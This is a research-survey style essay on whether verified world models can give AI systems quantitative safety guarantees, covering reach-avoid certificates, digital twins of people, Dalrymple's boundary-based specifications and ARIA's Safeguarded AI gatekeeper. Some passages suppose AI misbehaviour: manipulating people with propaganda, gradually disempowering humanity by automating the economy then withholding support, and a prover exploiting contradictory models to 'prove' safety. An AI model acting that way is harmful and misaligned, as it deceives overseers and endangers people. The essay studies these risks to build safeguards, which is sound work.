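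The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that failures spread before anyone can stop them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls this unnecessarily pessimistic and recommends a systems approach instead. Perrow generalised from past accidents, and engineers can make a system less complex or less tightly coupled by simplifying it or adding time to respond. But a modern economy is the kind of system he had in mind, and the people building a world model of it couldn't redesign the economy itself.

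### How much of the critics' argument survives?

Theorems show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but also that they make a safe whole when they start safely, their guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions, and they interact only through the connections in the model. So critics are wrong if they mean that proofs about parts can never establish the safety of the whole.

Their better argument is about the last condition, that the list of connections is complete. No proof inside the model can show this, because the proof takes the list as given. Whether people usually miss an important connection is a question about engineering, and Rowhammer and the Mars Polar Lander are evidence that capable teams do. These cases don't show that every list is incomplete, but they make a risk bound of one in ten thousand hard to justify if nobody has estimated the chance of a missing connection.

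Designers can reduce that chance by building systems with fewer ways to interact. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes building capable AI from agents with deliberately limited information, resources and authority, connected through explicit interfaces. For example, the agent that reads confidential files might be allowed to send the email agent only a yes or a no. Those answers could still leak information, but designers could calculate the maximum amount. A thousand answers can carry at most 1,000 bits, enough for about a sentence of ordinary text.

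Other researchers are working on how to combine the evidence. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) attaches a machine-readable safety claim to each component of an AI system and gives rules for combining the claims. In a case study, the software blocked deployments that broke a safety policy. Such rules must account for how the components interact as well as how each one scored alone, or they will approve the pair of agents in Spera's example. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists work by Fernando Rosas, one of Hyland's co-authors, on world models made from compositional abstractions at several scales.

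Design helps most where engineers control the connections between parts, as they do in chips, robot cells and, to a lesser extent, power grids. In these systems, engineers can turn the critics' argument into a list of things to check, such as spare capacity on each power line or a limit on how often a program can open a row of memory.

Modellers have to discover the existing connections in cells, ecosystems and economies, and an AI's actions may create new ones. For an AI that manages an epidemic, engineers could strictly limit the orders it can send to hospitals and power stations, and prove that the software enforces those limits. But they couldn't limit how patients, voters and ministers respond to the orders and to one another.

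## Can people and institutions be included in the model?

Society is the hardest scale to include in a world model because people, unlike power lines, notice what an AI does, guess what it will do next and change their behaviour. A few also look for ways to exploit it. For some tasks, designers can avoid much of the difficulty by assuming very little about people, or by choosing a safety specification that barely depends on how society works.

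### People react to policies

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in economic data may disappear when a government tries to use it, because the pattern depends on what people expect the government to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose an AI that manages an epidemic learns from past outbreaks, when lockdowns came as a surprise, that a lockdown cuts travel by 60%. The AI then orders a lockdown whenever daily cases reach 1,000, and people soon learn the rule. When cases reach 900, many leave the city and take the infection with them. The 60% figure is now wrong because the AI's own policy has made lockdowns predictable.

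*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the critique to its own method, which uses past responses to policy surprises to predict the effects of new policies. If policy keeps surprising people in the same direction, they will notice and adjust, and the past responses will no longer apply. The paper also cites an exception for small enough changes, which the public may take a long time to notice. An AI could therefore rely on past data more safely if it made only modest changes, but these may not be enough in a crisis. The exception also gives no upper limit on how strongly people might react.

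Safety tests of machines can go out of date in the same way. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this record may stop being good evidence of its safety if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

Past frequencies are even less useful against someone trying to cause harm. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA might miss only one dangerous sequence in 10,000, but an attacker can keep submitting variants until one gets through.

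### A pedestrian who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. Their first answer is to treat people as nondeterministic, as the robot arm's world model does.

For example, a car might approach a pedestrian who can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. The car takes half a second to react and then loses 6 metres per second of speed every second. At a speed of v, it needs 0.5 + v/6 seconds to stop, during which the pedestrian can cover 1.5 + v/2 metres. If the pedestrian is d metres from the car's path, the car can always stop before the pedestrian reaches that path, provided that

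v ≤ 2d − 3.

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest provably safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 0 |
| 3 metres | 11 km/h |
| 5 metres | 25 km/h |
| 8.5 metres | 50 km/h |

This proof doesn't require a model of pedestrians' psychology, because it covers anyone who stays below the assumed maximum speed, even if they are drunk, distracted or deliberately trying to get hit. But the car would stop for someone standing on a narrow pavement, 1.5 metres from its path. For it to drive normally in a city, the designers would have to assume more, for instance that people seldom step into the road without looking. In Dalrymple and colleagues' outline of a self-driving car, the main system relies on probabilistic models of people, while a backup system maintains a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions. Monitors check whether the main system's assumptions still hold.

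The bound is useful because the car only has to look ahead until it can stop. The pedestrian can get 3 metres away in a second, 180 metres in a minute and almost 11 kilometres in an hour. A plan meant to be safe for an hour without new observations would have to allow for the pedestrian being almost anywhere in the city.

### Advice, persuasion and trade

An AI that gives advice has no equivalent of the pedestrian's top speed. If R(a) is the set of responses that the model permits after an action a, the bound on the probability of harm is

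h(a) = max P(harm | a, r), over all responses r in R(a).

Suppose an AI advises a patient to take a short walk after surgery. The patient might rest, take the walk, or run ten kilometres and collapse. If the model permits all three, h(a) is close to 1. It is also close to 1 if the AI recommends rest or stays silent, because the patient could still go running. The bound is vacuous because it is equally high for every action.

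Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the AI doesn't solve this. If the patient may respond in any way, the model has to allow for a patient who rests when the AI is silent and runs when it speaks. To rule that out, the modeller must make an assumption about how advice changes behaviour, and nondeterminism was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Groups are harder still, because the proof must cover everyone acting at once. Suppose a bank has 10,000 equal depositors and keeps 10% of their money in cash. It runs out if more than 1,000 of them empty their accounts on the same day. If each depositor independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the bank would almost never run out. But in a bank run, people withdraw their money because others are doing so. Under a worst-case model, an AI could prove the bank safe only if the bank kept all the deposits in cash, which would mean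 it couldn't lend them out.

Institutions can sometimes supply the missing limit. If nobody may withdraw more than 10% of their balance in a day, the cash will last at least a day, however frightened people are, and the bank can use that time to raise more. An AI that buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than it spends, so a spending cap limits its losses. But these rules don't limit the wider effects, such as depositors being unable to pay their rent or a crash when the AI sells its shares.

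Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest combining strong models of machines with weaker models of society. A hospital's AI might come with a proof that a drug pump never exceeds a set dose, and a much less certain estimate of whether patients follow their treatment. If the pump fails with a probability of at most one in a million, and the assumption about patients is wrong with a probability of up to 5%, then the upper bound on the probability that a claim relying on both is wrong is just over 5%. Making the pump ten times more reliable would barely change that bound. Mixing models is therefore most useful when the important safety claims depend only on the machines.

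### Rules that need little social science

Dalrymple's plan tries to choose such claims. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of everything people value.

The plan depends on what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his definition. The hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of the world's course over a limited period, each scored at zero or below, and that keeping every score near zero is feasible and would make humanity's survival very likely.

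Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example of protecting someone's hearing. Keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough, so nobody needs to understand music. This works because all music affects the ear through one measurable quantity. The rule does not limit what the words of a song might persuade a listener to do. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic that rules of this kind could ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warn that relying on such rules for decades could be risky.

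For harm to people, the measurable event might be the crossing of a boundary. The AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Dalrymple wants to express such boundaries as Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that separates an inside, I, from an outside, O, so that

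P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) P(O | B).

In other words, once we know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside.

A bullet or a virus has to cross the boundary of the body to do harm, and a verifier could check for such crossings without modelling the person's thoughts. Dalrymple therefore expects his approach to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

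In a later dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries is not sufficient for safety, and that the specification would need separate rules for things like clean air and water. Consent is another difficulty, because a system that simply protected skin would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even when the patient wanted the operation. Dalrymple hopes that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" could handle such cases, but he does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

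A commenter on the dialogue asked how much of a toxin someone could give another person before it counted as a violation, since even breath contains carbon dioxide. This objection seems manageable because toxicologists already set limits for many substances, and a specification could use those limits as the hearing rule uses 80 decibels.

### Manipulation and slow loss of influence

No similar limit exists for speech. Every sentence enters through the eyes or ears, and the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't distinguish a useful warning from a lie. Limiting the length of messages helps only a little, because the single word "sell" can ruin someone. Critch proposes that an AI should also respect a boundary around a person's ability to decide independently whether to correct it, but someone would still have to define which influences weaken that ability.

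A commenter on Dalrymple's list raised the extreme case of "memetic warfare", in which AI-generated arguments leave everyone effectively insane. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify this without first specifying human values or settling deep philosophical questions. Dalrymple replied that the only argument people would accept from the AI is a proof that its plan meets the specification.

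He also relied on two features of his design to discourage the AI from using propaganda. The AI would lose points if the world departed from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, and the world model would be deliberately vague about how people behave. Since the AI could not be sure where any interference would lead, it could best limit the largest possible departure by leaving people alone.

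On this view, some ignorance about people is a safety measure. An AI with a detailed model of how people respond to language could search for the words most likely to change their minds, and Dalrymple treats building such a model as misuse. Better social science could therefore tighten a guarantee but also make manipulation easier.

But his argument works only if the model's uncertainty grows when the AI interferes. If the model allows that people might do anything even when the AI leaves them alone, the largest possible departure is the same for every plan, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to avoid propaganda. Dalrymple's list also doesn't define a departure from the normal course of events. The commenter asked how to define one, since any useful action changes the future in many small ways.

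Boundaries also fail to capture a slow loss of influence. A commenter on the compilation imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The compilation's author replied that stopping would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised to support people. That might cover the AI's decision to stop, but not the growing dependence that made it deadly. People might agree to every stage because automated services were cheaper, while companies and governments that no longer needed their work had less and less reason to listen to them.

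Dalrymple's design includes a shutdown timer, so that people can regularly change course. The timer limits what a single plan can do, but not the total effect of many plans. If each week's plan transferred 0.5% of the decisions people still made to machines, people would keep 59% of their decisions after two years and 27% after five. The specification would need to limit the total effect. Dalrymple adds that the timer helps only if most people remain "physically and mentally intact", so it can't replace a rule against manipulation.

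### How well do simulated people match real ones?

A more accurate model of people would narrow the set of responses that a proof has to cover. Researchers are trying to build such models from large language models. One method is the digital twin, a language model that receives a person's answers to many questions and predicts that person's answers to new ones.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins made by giving a language model more than 500 answers from each person. In 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, they compared the answers of 1,784 people with those of their twins. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only demographics such as age and income. The correlation between the twins'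 answers and the people's averaged only 0.20.

The twins also tended to be too rational and too well informed. They strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic experiment's results were in the model's training data. This is a serious weakness in a world model, which has to predict responses to actions that no one has tried.

Reported scores can make digital twins look better than they are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again. But the same twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, may also make the model behave less like people. *Synthetic Personalities*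 (2026) reports a finding that it does so systematically.

Richer information about people improves some predictions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews and surveys to simulate 1,052 American adults. The table gives results from a revised version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

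| Test | Simulation | Same guess for everyone | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, share of answers correct | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The simulations predicted opinions and personality fairly well. In the games, where people made choices about sharing and trust for real money, the simulations did no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Predicting choices matters more for a world model than predicting opinions. The simulations also ranked the effects of five experiments almost correctly, but typically overestimated their size by a factor of 4.9.

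Other researchers simulate whole populations. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes a simulation of 8.4 million people in New York City. The developers checked the simulated population's overall behaviour against census and labour statistics. Such simulations might partly answer the Lucas critique, because researchers can place the simulated people in unprecedented situations and let them make new decisions. But *Position* warns that those decisions may reflect the language model's biases instead of the real population's behaviour.

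*LLM Economist* (2025) uses simulated workers to design taxes. How strongly the workers respond to taxes depends on the current rates, so the best rates keep changing. The workers also vote periodically on who sets the rates, which the paper presents as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique. This lets the simulated society adapt, but it doesn't show that a real one would adapt the same way. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most work on simulating people with language models isn't calibrated against real-world data.

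### Why average accuracy is not enough

A simulation of people can score well on average by giving typical answers, but a safety proof depends most on the people who are not typical. In tests of personality prediction, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stayed close to the population norm, and concluded that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

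Simulated people also tend to vary less than real people. In Park and colleagues' best simulations with Claude, the spread of survey answers was 87% of the real spread. Suppose reactions to an AI's message follow a bell curve, and one person in 10,000 reacts strongly enough to come to harm. A simulation with the right average but 87% of the spread would predict harm to about one person in 100,000, or about 100 people in a city of ten million instead of 1,000.

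Economic simulations are also tested on measures that fall short of what a proof needs. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) scores an economy of 100 simulated agents on how closely its fluctuations resemble real ones and whether it reproduces the timing of booms and recessions. A model could do well on both and still fail to predict the worst crash that an AI's trading might cause.

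More testing would help, but researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a harmful reaction to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below one in 10,000. The result would apply only to the kinds of message they had tested, and an AI that optimised its messages would soon produce other kinds.

Simulations are better suited to finding dangers than to ruling them out. If simulated depositors panic at an announcement, engineers can check whether real people might plausibly do the same and, if so, add panic to the responses the proof must cover. They can't leave panic out just because simulated depositors stay calm.

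## Do hierarchical and learned models make verification tractable?

Even where people are easy to model, a long task with many variables can be too complex for a verifier to handle. Researchers hope to split such a task into subtasks, verify each one over its own small region and short duration, and reason about a small graph of which subtasks can follow which. They also hope that AI can learn the models and search for the proofs. Both ideas have worked on small systems.

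### The reach-avoid certificate

Many subtasks have the same form: reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. A proof for such a subtask can consist of a function V that gives every state a number, rather like a danger score. With x for the present state, x′ for the next one and E for an average over random disturbances, the conditions are

V(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state,
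V(x) ≥ λ for every unsafe state,
E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ λ.

Here λ is a number above 1 and ε is a small positive number. If V meets all four conditions, the system reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ. Suppose λ is 100. The score starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, just as a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair casino has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. The system also can't wander forever, because its score would keep falling on average and eventually drop below zero, which the conditions rule out.

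Suppose a robot stands one metre from its charging point, and there is a hole in the floor four metres from the charging point. Each step takes it a metre towards the charging point with probability 0.9 and a metre away with probability 0.1. A valid certificate is

| Distance from charging point | 0 m (goal) | 1 m (start) | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m (hole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/8 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
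| Average V one step later | – | 0.91 | 7.3 | 58.4 | – |

The average is lower than the current value at all three positions where the robot can still move, so the chance of falling into the hole is at most 1/512, or about 0.20%. The true chance is 0.12%. Someone had to find the numbers in the middle row, but checking them takes only three short calculations, and the resulting bound holds for journeys of any length.

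### A task split into rooms

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses these certificates for longer tasks. The user describes the task in a logical language that can combine reach-avoid goals in sequence or as alternatives. The software turns this description into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space. Each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without entering an unsafe area.

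The algorithm works through the graph from the start. For each edge it trains a small neural network to control the system, using ordinary reinforcement learning, and then trains that controller together with a second network that serves as the certificate V. A checker either accepts the certificate or returns states where it fails, which become new training examples. By repeating this with different targets, the algorithm finds the highest probability p it can prove for the edge. It then calculates a bound for each region v,

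P(v) = max p(u, v) × P(u),

where u ranges over the regions that lead directly to v. If the bound for a region is already below what the user requires, the algorithm doesn't spend time on the edges that leave it. Finally, it joins the controllers along the best route, switching to the next one whenever the system arrives in a new region.

The test environment was a square floor divided into nine rooms, with two state variables and random disturbances at every step. A single controller trained to cross from one corner room to the opposite one sometimes hit a wall, and the algorithm couldn't prove anything about it. When the task was split up, the algorithm verified nine subtasks, with a limit of four hours for each, and the guaranteed success probabilities ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route used three of these subtasks, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about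 33% for the whole route.

A 33% guarantee is too low to be useful in practice, although the combined controller did not touch a wall in any of the plotted journeys. The experiment still showed that splitting a task can produce a proof when a direct attempt fails. The most obvious route, through the bottom-right room, could not be verified, so letting software try many routes was better than having a person choose one.

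The same multiplication sets a demanding standard for long tasks.

| Subtasks | Each at 99% | Each at 99.99% | Each at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.95% | 99.9995% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 99.95% |

To stay within Dalrymple's example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk, a task with 100 subtasks would need a guarantee of about 99.9999% for each.

### What must hold at the joints

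Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if every state in which one subtask can successfully end lies inside the verified starting set of the next. In the nine rooms, each subtask ends in a small square at the centre of a room, and the next subtask starts from that same square. The certificate for leaving the room holds wherever in the square the robot arrives.

The square can be this simple because the simulated robot's state is only its position. A real robot also has a speed, a battery level and perhaps a load. If it reaches the right square but is moving too fast to make the next turn, it is outside the next starting set, so the proof for the rest of the route doesn't apply. Designers can make the squares easier to reach by enlarging them, but the next controller then has to succeed from more states.

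The subtasks needn't succeed or fail independently, because each guarantee holds from every starting state, whatever happened earlier. But the model must include anything from the past that still affects the outcome. For example, a wet floor that makes the robot slip in one room may also make it slip in the next. If the model treats the slips as independent, the true chance of success could be lower than the product of the guaranteed probabilities.

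Splitting a task into subtasks also does not reduce the number of variables. A robot with 20 variables still has 20 in every room, so state explosion still occurs within each subtask unless the verifier can ignore some of them. Ignoring them requires a justification, such as a separate proof that they stay within limits until they matter again.

This is easier to arrange for rooms than for an epidemic. The subtask "contain the outbreak in one city" ends in a state that includes the number of infected travellers elsewhere, how exhausted the nurses are and whether the public will accept another lockdown. The next subtask's proof has to start from all of these. If nobody can bound them, the proofs for separate subtasks can't be joined into a proof for the whole plan, even if the graph of subtasks is small.

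### How neural certificates have improved

The guarantees of 2023 were low partly because of the certificates. A 99.9999% guarantee requires V to rise from 1 in the starting region to a million in the unsafe region, and a network that rises so steeply is hard to check. The checker divides the space into cells and tests one point in each. It accepts a cell only if V falls on average from that point by enough to guarantee an average fall from every other point in the cell. A steeper network needs smaller cells, so the checker has to test many more of them.

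In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) had the network represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In one of their numerical examples, this lets the cells be more than 60 times wider in each direction, which means about 3,600 times fewer cells with two variables. They also found a way to calculate a tighter bound on how steep a network can be, and their checker divides cells further only where this might help.

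On one task with two variables, the researchers' version of the older method couldn't prove 80% within half an hour. The new method proved 99.9999% in about three minutes, though one run in ten timed out.

Neural certificates can also prove facts about computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. To prove that the buffer will always become full again, a network assigns each state a whole number that falls at every clock tick until the buffer is full. It gives 8 to an empty buffer, then 7, 6 and so on, down to 1. The number can't fall forever, so the buffer must eventually fill. A solver then searches for any step where the buffer isn't yet full and the number doesn't fall. If no such step exists, the proof is complete for runs of every length.

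ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded this work. The method completed 180 of 194 tasks, while the best commercial tool tested completed 156 and the better of two academic tools completed 117. It failed on all ten tasks for one design, a display controller, because training got stuck. The table shows the largest systems certified in each of these two papers and the easier tasks from Badings and colleagues.

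| System | State variables | Neurons in the hidden layers | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including a pendulum and collision avoidance | 2 | 128, 128 and 128 | 99.9999% | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Triple integrator, a standard control problem | 3 | 128, 128 and 128 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| Robot moving on a plane | 3 | 128, 128 and 128 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 128, 128 and 128 | 99.99% | Up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |
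| Ten kinds of circuit | Digital registers | 8 and 5 | Every possible run | 180 of 194 tasks within 5 hours each |

The first four rows are from Badings and colleagues and the last is from Giacobbe and colleagues. The guarantees are now high enough for long chains of subtasks, but the number of variables has barely grown. A job that took minutes with three variables failed half the time with four.

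Verification scales better for circuits for two reasons. The solver works directly with whole numbers and logical rules, so it doesn't need to divide a space into cells. The model is also exact, because the circuit's design file defines what the circuit does at every clock tick. This exactness doesn't extend to the physical chip, where faults such as Rowhammer can occur.

Each neural-network controller that Badings and colleagues certified has about 34,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions. The size gap matters less because a large AI could design a small controller and its certificate, and the verifier would never need to examine the large AI. But the small controller would have to be good enough for the task.

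The software that checks these certificates is also larger than the few hundred lines that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for. Giacobbe and colleagues use a general-purpose solver, and Badings and colleagues run their checks on a graphics processor. Anyone who relies on the guarantees has to trust that software, unless the solver produces a proof that a simpler program can check.

Later papers have extended certificates to other kinds of system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers motion in continuous time and trains the controller and certificate together. According to the paper, developers otherwise tend to retrain a controller repeatedly without knowing how it should change. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses polynomials instead of neural networks, so it can find the certificate and controller by convex optimisation, a well-understood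 type of calculation.

Some controllers can act only at moments of contact, as when a paddle hits a ball. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) gives certificates for this case, with no time limit on reaching the goal. It also bounds the average number of contacts needed to reach the goal. A filter based on the certificate can correct the actions of any other controller, much as SARA shield checks a robot arm's intended movements.

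### Learned models with a measured error

All these certificates need a model of the system. Delgrange argues that methods combining learning with verification usually assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, assume fully known equations, or don't scale to large problems. The alternative is to learn a small model from experience and measure its error.

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) did this for an agent crossing a large grid, again divided into rooms, with moving obstacles that try to hit it. The paper assumes that the rules inside each room are unknown and that the agent can explore a room only in a simulator. For each room and each exit, the algorithm jointly learns a model with a limited number of states, a function φ that assigns every real state to one of them, and a controller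 that takes only the model's states as input.

The error measure compares two predictions for each state and action. One comes from letting the real system move and then applying φ. The other comes from the small model. Let D be the share of probability that the two predictions place differently. The error L is the average of D over the states and actions that occur when the controller runs:

L = E[D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))],

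where P is the real rule and P̄ the model's. A sound abstraction would need a limit on this difference in every state, but L is only an average.

If V is the controller's true chance of success, discounted so that slow successes count for less, and V̂ is the model's prediction, then

|V − V̂| ≤ L × H / (1 − γ),

where H is the average number of steps in an attempt and γ is the discount factor. For attempts of 100 steps and a γ of 0.99, the gap can be up to 10,000 times L. To trust the prediction to within one percentage point, L would have to be at most one in a million.

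The algorithm can't calculate L exactly, so it estimates an upper limit by running the controller and recording the probability the model gave to each next state that occurred. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. Apart from sampling error, it never underestimates L, but it can be far too high. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each result a probability of ½, so its estimated error is ½ although its true error is zero. Even if each step has a 99% chance of leading to the usual next state and a 1% chance of leading to one alternative, a perfect model gets an estimated error of about 2%, which makes the resulting bound vacuous over attempts of 100 steps.

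The number of observations needed can also be large. One of their formulas bounds the average gap over all the states the controller visits. With γ = 0.99, keeping the statistical part of this bound below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 150 million steps. A fast simulator could supply these, but a robot taking ten steps a second would need almost six months.

In practice, the method did better than such calculations suggest. A standard learning algorithm couldn't learn to cross the whole grid, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller crossed with high probability, and its measured success rate was close to the model's prediction. This agreement is good evidence that the models were accurate in this test, though it is weaker than a tight bound.

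A learned model also changes the condition that must hold when the agent switches from one controller to the next. Delgrange and colleagues calculate a controller's average success over the points where the agent is expected to enter a room, rather than requiring it to succeed from every point where the agent might enter. Suppose a controller always succeeds from 95% of the expected entry points and always fails from the rest. Its average is 95%, but if the previous controller always delivers the agent to the bad points, its real success rate is zero.

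Their high-level planner handles part of this problem by recording which door the agent came through. In one of their examples, the safe way to cross a room depends on the entrance, so a planner given only the current room would sometimes choose an unsafe route. Recording the door is enough if the door determines where the agent is likely to be, but it may not be if a new controller in the previous room changes where in the doorway the agent enters.

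### When conditions change

The statistical guarantee covers one controller in the environment the data came from, and it allows for a stated probability that the data were misleading. It also assumes that φ always distinguishes dangerous states from safe ones, so someone must have labelled every kind of danger correctly.

If the floor becomes slippery or the obstacles learn new tactics, L may rise, and the old data won't show it. Changing the controller has a similar effect, because the new one visits different states. And since L is an average, it can be as low as one in a million even if the model is completely wrong about a state the controller visits once in a million steps, which might be the state that matters. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

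Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent operates. In the warehouse robot example, the verifier would mark the rarely visited shortcut as uncertified, whatever the model predicted about it. The robot could then avoid the shortcut or collect more data there. If traffic changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier would reject risky updates to the robot's policy.

A related method, called safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is still plausible given the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. This protects against choosing a policy because of one model's mistake, but Delgrange acknowledges that existing versions need a lot of data and work mainly on small problems. A version for deep learning has supporting theorems but no practical algorithm that plans with the world model.

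When a change is known and limited, much of an old proof may still hold. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover guarantees from a certificate after a system changes. In the corridor example, if the floor becomes slippery only at the three-metre mark, the calculations for one and two metres are still correct, and the verifier needs to repeat only the one for three metres. But somebody first has to notice the change and find out where it applies.

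### What stronger AI changes

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify a large system, but it is now a much weaker one. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person writing 100 lines every working day would need about 700 years to write that much. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the proof was correct, one day after its release.

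ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes using this ability for engineering, through an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products. For the methods in this section, such agents could propose subtasks, choose the regions where those subtasks join, and look for certificates.

AI would help less if it only found the same certificates faster. Giacobbe and colleagues' networks usually took less than five minutes to train, and on 97% of tasks, training was faster than checking. In Badings and colleagues' method, too, the computation needed to cover the space with cells limits the number of variables. AI could make a bigger difference by finding certificates that are easier to check. For example, taking the logarithm of V made a proof possible on a task where the older method had failed completely. An AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis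 might well find better ideas of this kind.

The circuit problems that Giacobbe and colleagues solve belong to a class called PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements in this class have no certificate that is quick to check. Engineers can often avoid such cases by designing systems that are easy to verify, but they can't redesign an ecosystem in this way.

The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually favourable case, because its meaning was already precise. A mathematician can compare the few lines of the formal statement with the original and rely on the computer to check the other 17 million lines. A claim that an AI's epidemic plan is safe can't be stated so briefly, because it includes the whole world model. The proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the model has the virus spreading half as fast as it really does.

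A strong prover can make some modelling mistakes more dangerous. Suppose one team's hospital model guarantees that at most 100 patients arrive each day, while another team's epidemic model guarantees at least 200 in the same situation. These guarantees contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the combined model can be used to prove that no patient is ever harmed. A person writing the proof by hand would probably notice the problem, but an automated prover searching for any valid proof may use the contradiction because it gives the shortest one.

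Verifiers can guard against this by requiring evidence that the combined model allows at least one complete course of events from each starting state. They can also ask the AI to try to prove the opposite of the safety claim. If it can prove both the claim and its opposite, the model contradicts itself. These checks catch inconsistency, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the virus.

Stronger AI can help with that problem too, by reading more of the scientific literature and designing better experiments. Delgrange suggests a cycle in which a language model writes a small world model as a program, a verifier checks it for inconsistencies, and the language model revises it after the agent gathers new experience. Delgrange warns that verification could slow the cycle and that errors in the model or the specification could grow as the cycle repeats. Gathering experience also takes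 time. AI agents can write a million lines of proof overnight, but if a vaccine's side effects take six weeks to appear, measuring them still takes six weeks.

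## What has the largest attempt to build such models shown?

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build verified world models for AI. When the programme launched, The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA would spend £59 million on it. The programme has produced useful theory, but ARIA has not reported a safety guarantee for an AI system acting in the physical world. Since late 2025 it has turned towards software, where models are most exact.

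### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only after it had been proved safe for its task. Other AI models would help write the world model and specification, train the controller and search for the proof. He divided the work into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection.

| Strand | Objection | Planned demonstration |
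|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Software with which specialists who aren't mathematicians can model power grids or epidemics and link the models |
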